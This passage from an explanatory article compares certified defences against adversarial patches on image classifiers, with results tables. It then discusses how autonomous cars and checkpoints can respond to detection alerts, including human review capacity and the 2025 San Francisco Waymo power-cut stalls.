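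The third row never leads to a certificate, but the proof shows that it matters because certifying an image with one patch requires working out how MRCert would behave with two.

A clean image has round-trip certification if the classifier labels it correctly under every combination of four masks. PatchCleanser requires the same condition for recovery from two patches.

### What MRCert achieves

Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 random images from each dataset, using the same numbers of starting patches and refinement steps as in their tests of HiCert. They compared MRCert with PatchCURE on the same network. The last two columns count only images on which the attack fooled the undefended classifier.

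| Dataset | Patch side | Correct label, MRCert | Correct label, PatchCURE | Correct label with a certificate, MRCert | Correct label with a certificate, PatchCURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 16 pixels | 62.4% | 67.6% | 35.1% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 32 pixels | 49.0% | 62.2% | 24.8% | 0% |
| ImageNette | 16 pixels | 97.4% | 98.4% | 88.1% | 0% |
| ImageNette | 32 pixels | 95.2% | 98.0% | 80.2% | 0% |
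| CIFAR-10 | 16 pixels | 93.0% | 94.4% | 41.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 pixels | 82.4% | 91.0% | 46.6% | 0% |

The 35.1% on ImageNet is MRCert's adversarial certified accuracy for a 16-pixel patch, which covers about 0.5% of the image. That is 150 of the 427 images that the attack made the classifier mislabel. PatchCURE recovered more labels but couldn't certify any of them, as the proof implies. The attack targeted the shared base classifier without accounting for either defence's rule, so a better attack might lower the figures.

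Results on the full set of clean images give a lower bound that holds against any attack within the limit. With a 16-pixel patch, MRCert had a clean accuracy of 81.3% and round-trip certification for 38.7% of the images. The 35.1% is below this bound only because it excludes the 73 images on which the attack failed, almost all of which received certificates. A vote with Yatsura and colleagues' certificate reached a clean accuracy of 71.4% and round-trip certification for 30.5%. Its lower clean accuracy also makes its certificates less trustworthy, because it could certify a wrong label on more images.

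Zhou and colleagues don't report the number of classifier runs. Using 36 image masks would produce 7,806 distinct copies with up to three masks and 66,711 with up to four. MRCert reduces the work by using PatchCURE's divided network, whose first half runs only once per image. Checking all 50,000 ImageNet test images took 34 hours on one RTX 3090 graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

Unlike the check behind certified accuracy, a run-time certificate has to arrive with the label, so the time taken to compute it delays the system in use. A car at 50 km/h travels about 33 metres in 2.4 seconds.

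### Treating a missing certificate as an alert

MRCert doesn't raise alerts, but a system could flag every label without a certificate as suspicious. Zhou and colleagues don't analyse this use, but its guarantee follows from the certificate's definition. If MRCert labels the clean original correctly, any certified label on a patched version must also be correct, so the system would flag every wrong label on a patched version.

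The ImageNet results then divide the images as follows:

| Under any one allowed patch | 16-pixel patch | 32-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|
| The label is correct and has a certificate | 38.7% | 15.6% |
| The label is correct, but the certificate may be missing | 19.1% | 23.9% |
| The label may be wrong, but then has no certificate | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| The label is wrong even without a patch, and a certificate may vouch for it | 18.7% | 18.7% |

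For the images in the first row, one defence warns, recovers the label and vouches for it, and an attacker can't remove the certificate to force the system into its fallback. The images in the first three rows all have certified detection, which gives a certified accuracy of 81.3%, the same as the clean accuracy.

The drawback is that MRCert warns on many clean images. It issues no certificate for about 29% of the clean images it labels correctly with the 16-pixel limit, and for 51% with the 32-pixel limit. The 51% figure is close to the false alert rate of HiCert with a threshold of 0.8, which has a similar certified accuracy for detection.

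CrossCert protects more images from forced alerts than MRCert does. Its unwavering accuracy for a 32-pixel patch is 39.5%, compared with 15.6% for MRCert's round-trip certification, although the networks differ. But the absence of a CrossCert alert doesn't certify an incoming image, because an uncertified image may get a wrong label without an alert.

### When the patch breaks the assumption

All these guarantees assume that the incoming image is clean or carries one patch within the size limit. The limit is strict. The following figures apply to the 36 masks built for a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, each 64 pixels wide:

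| Actual patch side | Share of positions where one mask hides the whole patch |
|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 100% |
| 33 pixels | 96% |
| 48 pixels | 33% |
| 64 pixels | 0.1% |
| 65 pixels or more | 0% |

If a patch is even one pixel too wide, an attacker who knows the masks can place it where no mask fully covers it. The attack may still fail, because the thin edge left visible may not be enough to control the label.

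If the attack changes only some of the labels, a detector still raises an alert because the labels disagree. Double masking may return a wrong label in the same situation with no sign of trouble. If the attacker turns every label on a 50 km/h sign into 100, all the defences fail:

| Defence | Output for the attacked sign |
|---|---|
| Basic detector | 100, no alert |
| Double masking | 100, as for an untouched 100 sign |
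| CrossCert | 100, no alert if the vote also returns 100 |
| MRCert | 100, with a certificate |

MRCert's failure is the most dangerous if the system uses certificates to decide when it can act without a check. This failure can happen only if the patch is too large for any three masks to hide together, because otherwise one of the copies MRCert examines would be free of the patch.

Two separate patches within the size limit are less of a problem for MRCert. If the clean image has round-trip certification, MRCert still returns the correct label, usually through its third test, which doesn't provide a certificate. On other images, the proof no longer applies, because undoing one patch doesn't restore the clean image.

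A defender can raise the limit to allow for larger patches, but the run-time certificate soon disappears. Zhou and colleagues found that neither PatchCURE nor the vote could certify any image against two patches of 48 pixels or more, though a 48-pixel patch covers less than 5% of the image. MRCert's round-trip condition is the same as PatchCURE's condition for two patches, so at that size it too would not guarantee a certificate for any attacked image.

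## What should a system do after an alert?

An alert means only that the labels disagree or, with HiCert, that the classifier was unsure about a masked copy. It doesn't show whether there was an attack, where a patch might be, or which label is correct. Huang and colleagues point out that a smear on the lens or an unfamiliar object can have the same effect as a patch, so even if something has altered the image, it may not have been an attacker.

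### What the detection papers propose

The papers on certified detection rely on a fallback after an alert but don't specify it. In *CrossCert*, Zhou and colleagues suggest discarding the flagged image or passing it on with the warning attached. In their paper on HiCert, Zhou and colleagues suggest handling flagged images "with care" and using the others as usual. Huang and colleagues give the example of a driving assistant that asks the driver to take over or acts conservatively. They add that rejecting an image helps only if a fallback is available.

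The experiments in these papers measure how many images trigger alerts and how reliable the labels are on the remaining images. They don't measure how well any fallback works, how long it takes or what it costs. Even discarding an image is simple only in some settings. A camera that films a sign for several seconds can drop one frame and use the others, but a system with a single photograph has no other image to classify.

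### Running the second round

A system can respond to an alert by trying to recover the label with double masking. The first round of double masking is the same procedure as masking-based detection, as Zhou and colleagues note in *CrossCert*, so the detector has already classified the 36 masked copies. If the program stores those results, a second round for one dissenting mask takes 35 more classifier runs, or about 0.6 seconds at 16.7 milliseconds per run. In the worst case, the second round takes 630 runs, or about 10.5 seconds. Images that don't trigger an alert need no extra runs.

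The recovered label is correct for any attacked image whose clean version has two-mask correctness, but the system can't check that condition on an incoming image. It can check which of the algorithm's exits returned the label. With CrossCert's revised algorithm, an image with two-mask correctness never reaches the last exit, so a system that uses this version should reject any label from that exit and use another fallback.

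Recovery works less well on clean images that trigger alerts. A rough estimate is possible from the figures that Xiang and colleagues report for one vision transformer on ImageNet. For every 1,000 clean images:

- The undefended classifier labels 848 correctly. A basic detector raises no alert on 743 of these, so 105 correct labels come with an alert.
- Double masking labels 839 correctly, including the same 743. It therefore gives the correct label for 96 of the images with an alert.
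- The classifier mislabels 152 images. If 38% of these errors are silent, as in the HiCert experiments, the other 94 trigger an alert.

The recovered label is then correct for 96 of 199 alerts (48%), slightly fewer than the original label (53%). On attacked images with certified detection, the recovered label is correct at least 84% of the time, because 84% of those images also have certified recovery. The rates differ because the clean images that trigger alerts are mostly hard to classify, while a patch can trigger an alert on an easy image. When attacks are rare, nearly all alerts come from the hard clean images, so a recovered ImageNet label is correct about half the time.

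### Recovery without a certificate

Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, in *Saliuitl*, describe a defence that looks for a patch first and tries to recover the label only if it finds one. Neither stage has a certificate. The method works as follows:

1. The program takes the output of an early layer of the classifier and marks the neurons whose activity exceeds a threshold. It repeats this for 20 thresholds.
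2. A small neural network receives the number of marked neurons at each threshold and measures of how they cluster. It produces a score, and a high score counts as an alert.
3. After an alert, the program fills in the most active regions of the image using the surrounding pixels. It starts with a small area and enlarges it step by step.
4. The program stops when the label changes or when the next area would cover at least half the image.

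The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The recovery rate is the share of successful attacks after which the defence restored the original label. The loss rate is the share of the same images, without a patch, on which the defence turned a correct label into a wrong one.

| Attack | Recovery rate | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| One patch | 88.7% | 0.7% |
| Two patches | 85.4% | 0.6% |
| Four patches | 84.4% | 0.9% |
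| Triangular patch | 50.7% | 6.1% |

Byrd Victorica and colleagues tried 100 alert thresholds and reported the best result for each attack. A deployed system would need a single threshold set in advance, so it would probably do somewhat worse.

The loss rate stays low because the program changes an image only after an alert. After a false alert, however, the stopping rule makes an error more likely, because the program keeps filling in regions until the correct label changes or it runs out of allowed area. Double masking is stricter because it accepts a dissenting label only if that label stays the same under every second mask.

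The comparison with PatchCleanser in the same experiments is hard to accept. Byrd Victorica and colleagues report a recovery rate of 59.5% against one patch and a loss rate of 57.2% for it. Xiang and colleagues found that PatchCleanser's double masking lowered their vision transformer's clean accuracy by only about one point, and a different network seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

An attacker who knows how Saliuitl works can design a patch that also lowers the alert score. In a test on object detection, Saliuitl detected and recovered from such patches less often, but the patches also fooled the undefended model less often. This trade-off is encouraging, but a better attack might avoid it, and no theorem rules that out.

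### When to act on a recovered label

C. K. Chow's 1970 analysis of classification with a reject option gives a rule for this choice. Let p be the probability that the recovered label is wrong after an alert. Let C_error be the cost of acting on a wrong label and C_fallback the cost of the fallback. If acting on a correct label costs nothing, the system should act when

p · C_error < C_fallback,

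or equivalently when p is below C_fallback / C_error. The example below uses invented costs and assumes that p is 10%.

| Situation | Cost of the fallback | Cost of a wrong label | Act if p is below | Decision at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 50 km/h, recovered label 100; the fallback is to stay at 50 | 1 | 200 | 0.5% | Stay at 50 |
| Car at 100 km/h, recovered label 50; the fallback is to stay at 100 | 20 | 5 | Any value | Slow to 50 |
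| Car whose only fallback is to stop in its lane | 50 | 200 | 25% | Use the label |
| Checkpoint, possible weapon; the fallback is to inspect the item | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% | Inspect |

The first two rows concern the same kind of sign but lead to opposite decisions. Wrongly speeding up is much more dangerous than wrongly slowing down, so a car can accept a recovered label that lowers its speed and reject one that raises it. But a car that suddenly slows to 30 km/h on a motorway is also a hazard. A stored map of speed limits could help the car reject implausibly low values.

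At the checkpoint, no recovery method comes close to the required error rate, so staff should inspect every item that triggers an alert. The second round might still help them decide which items to inspect first.

### Why average error rates mislead

A developer might estimate p from a large sample of past alerts. This works if future alerts resemble past ones, but an attacker can make them differ by choosing the sign, the patch and the time of the attack.

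Take the car whose only fallback is to stop in its lane. It acts on recovered labels as long as p is below 25%, and p has been 10% in the past. An attacker now finds a sign for which double masking returns the wrong label and puts a sticker on it. If f is the share of alerts that come from this attack, the overall error rate becomes

p = (1 − f) · 10% + f · 100%.

The average error rate exceeds 25% only when f is greater than one in six. Suppose the fleet has 100,000 ordinary alerts and another 1,000 at the sign with the sticker. The average error rate rises from 10% to 10.9%, so the system still acts on the label under the rule. But the label at that sign is wrong every time, so acting on it has an expected loss of 200, compared with 50 for stopping.

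Certified accuracy doesn't fully solve this problem. Saxena and colleagues' retrained ResNet-50 had certified recovery on 60.0% of signs, which limits p to 40% if the attacker picks signs at random. An attacker who picks an uncertified sign may be able to raise p to 100%. A run-time certificate would help, provided the patch is within the size limit and the system labels the clean sign correctly. Otherwise, the safest decisions are those that don't depend on p, such as slowing to 50 in the second row.

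The cost of the fallback can also rise during an attack, as more cars stop or more requests reach the same reviewers.

### Asking a person

A person who sees the original image can often recognise both the sign and the sticker. This is simplest when a driver is already in the car and watching the road. A remote reviewer takes longer, so the system needs a safe way to wait.

The number of reviewers required is at least

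N = λ · q · s / 3600,

where λ is the number of images per hour, q the share that trigger an alert and s the number of seconds per review. At a checkpoint with 1,000 items an hour and 30 seconds per review, the basic rule's ImageNet alert rate of 24.1% would occupy two reviewers full time. HiCert with a threshold of 0.8 would need five.

A team that can handle the average load may take a long time to recover from a surge. Three reviewers can check 360 items an hour, more than the 241 alerts the basic rule produces on average. If an attacker forces an alert on every item for one hour, 640 items are still waiting at the end. Once the attack ends, the backlog shrinks by 119 items an hour, so clearing it takes more than five hours.

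Remote help for driverless cars relies on a small number of people. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents answer specific questions rather than drive the cars, and the car's software can reject their advice. A signal takes about 150 to 250 milliseconds one way between car and agent, so most of any long wait is spent waiting for a free agent.

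These agents could not review every alert from a patch detector. Suppose all 3,000 cars are on the road, each passes 30 signs an hour, and the detector alerts on 28.8% of those signs, as PatchCensor did on the German benchmark after fine-tuning. The agents would receive about 26,000 requests an hour, and at 30 seconds per request, 216 agents would be busy full-time. A car at 50 km/h would also travel more than 400 metres in those 30 seconds, so the answer would come long after the car had passed the sign.

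### The San Francisco power cut

A substation fire, not an attack, caused the power cut of 20 December 2025 that left Waymo's cars waiting for remote answers. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator that includes figures disclosed by Waymo, reports that 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and together made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes.

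In 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to retrieve it. Waymo told reporters about 62 manual retrievals by its roadside staff or tow trucks, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). (The article also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the filing shows that this was the number of stops, not cars.)

The company's emergency hotline was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. SFMTA also reports that a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but suspending service doesn't clear cars that are already stuck, and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

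A Waymo representative played down the effect on emergency services, telling the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The fire department recorded three incidents, but the city considers the count incomplete because its staff were busy with the emergency.

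The cause of the stops is less certain than their number. Waymo attributes the delays to a spike in requests for confirmation, and Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) repeats that explanation from the company's statement. Waymo told the regulator in a filing that it can't always determine whether a stopped car needed the help it received. The city also has trouble separating the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut.

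The power cut shows a weakness in planning for average demand. Requests usually come from different cars with different problems, but the power cut gave hundreds of cars the same problem. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. In response to the event, it gave its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

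A sticker on a busy sign could cause a similar but smaller surge of alerts. The operator could group them by location, have one person examine the sign, and send that person's answer to every car that approaches it. This would greatly reduce the work, but a mistake by that person would affect all the cars.

### Slowing down or stopping

A car also needs a fallback for when remote staff don't answer. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told a US senator that its trucks would then carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This fallback doesn't depend on how many requests are waiting for staff, but it requires somewhere safe to pull over.

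Vehicle regulations call such a response a minimal-risk manoeuvre. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car while a person remains ready to take over. If that person doesn't respond to a request to do so, the car must begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre, no sooner than ten seconds after the request started. It slows down in its lane until it stops, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. From 50 km/h, braking at that rate takes about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres.

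The regulation assumes there is a driver to ask, but a robotaxi has none. Senator Markey's office argues in a report that fully driverless vehicles therefore need much stricter safeguards for remote assistance.

An alert on a speed-limit sign rarely justifies a full stop, because the car can still detect the road and other vehicles and is missing only the speed limit. Keeping to the lower of its current limit and the mapped limit is usually less disruptive. It also gives an attacker much less reason to force an alert, since the car keeps moving. An alert on an unidentified sign at a junction is more serious, because the sign might require the car to give way. The car could then treat the junction as a four-way stop, as Waymo's cars do when the traffic lights are out.

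### Taking another look

A car approaching a sign can classify several frames before it has to decide. The extra frames may help if a reflection or a passing lorry caused the disagreement, but not if the same mask hides the digits in every frame.

The system also needs a rule for combining the frames. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of getting a wrong label past the detector in any one frame, and the car sees ten frames. If the car accepted a label after any one frame without an alert, the attack would succeed about 40% of the time. If the car instead required all ten frames to pass, and each clean frame had a 28.8% chance of an alert, it would reject about 97% of untouched signs. Both calculations assume the frames are independent, but frames of the same sign are usually similar, so the real effects would be smaller.

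A source that doesn't depend on the sign's appearance, such as a map, is more useful. The map may be out of date, though, especially near roadworks. If it matches the recovered label, that is much stronger evidence for the label than a second photograph of the same sticker. If the two differ, the lower speed limit is normally safer.

### Recording the alert and inspecting the object

After an alert, the system should save the original image, the labels of the masked copies, the location and the fallback it used. Someone can then examine the sign and remove a sticker or replace the sign. This can protect later cars, though it doesn't help the one that raised the alert.

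One alert is weak evidence of tampering, but a change in how often one sign triggers alerts is stronger evidence. Some signs will trigger alerts regularly because a mask hides their digits. If a sign triggered an alert for 5 of every 100 cars last week and does so for 95 of every 100 today, something about it has probably changed. Dirt, damage or a software update could also be responsible, so the operator should compare the sign with nearby ones before sending someone out.

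This approach works for fixed objects that many cameras see. It doesn't work when an item passes through a checkpoint only once, or when an attacker removes the sticker before anyone arrives. The operator also has to act on the records, which is unlikely if each one leads to a separate inspection and most of the signs are untouched.

### Matching the response to the setting

The choice depends mainly on whether a person can help in time and whether the system can safely wait:

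| Setting | Is a person available? | Is stopping safe? | Time to decide | Response to an alert | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed checkpoint | Yes | Yes, the item can wait | Minutes | Inspect the item | Hold the queue and call more staff |
| Sorting harmless goods | Sometimes | Yes | Seconds to hours | Run the second round and apply the cost rule | Set the item aside |
| Speed-limit sign, driver in the car | Yes | Not always | Seconds | Keep to the lower known limit and tell the driver | Ask the driver to take over |
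| Speed-limit sign, driverless car | Remotely, perhaps too late | Often not | Seconds | Keep to the lower known limit and log the sign | Slow down and pull over where it is safe |
| Unidentified sign at a junction, driverless car | Remotely, after a wait | Briefly, before the junction | Seconds to a minute | Treat it as a four-way stop | Pull over clear of the junction |
| Many driverless cars with the same problem | Too few people | Not for all of them at once | Minutes | Send one checked answer to all the cars | Clear emergency routes first and pause new trips |
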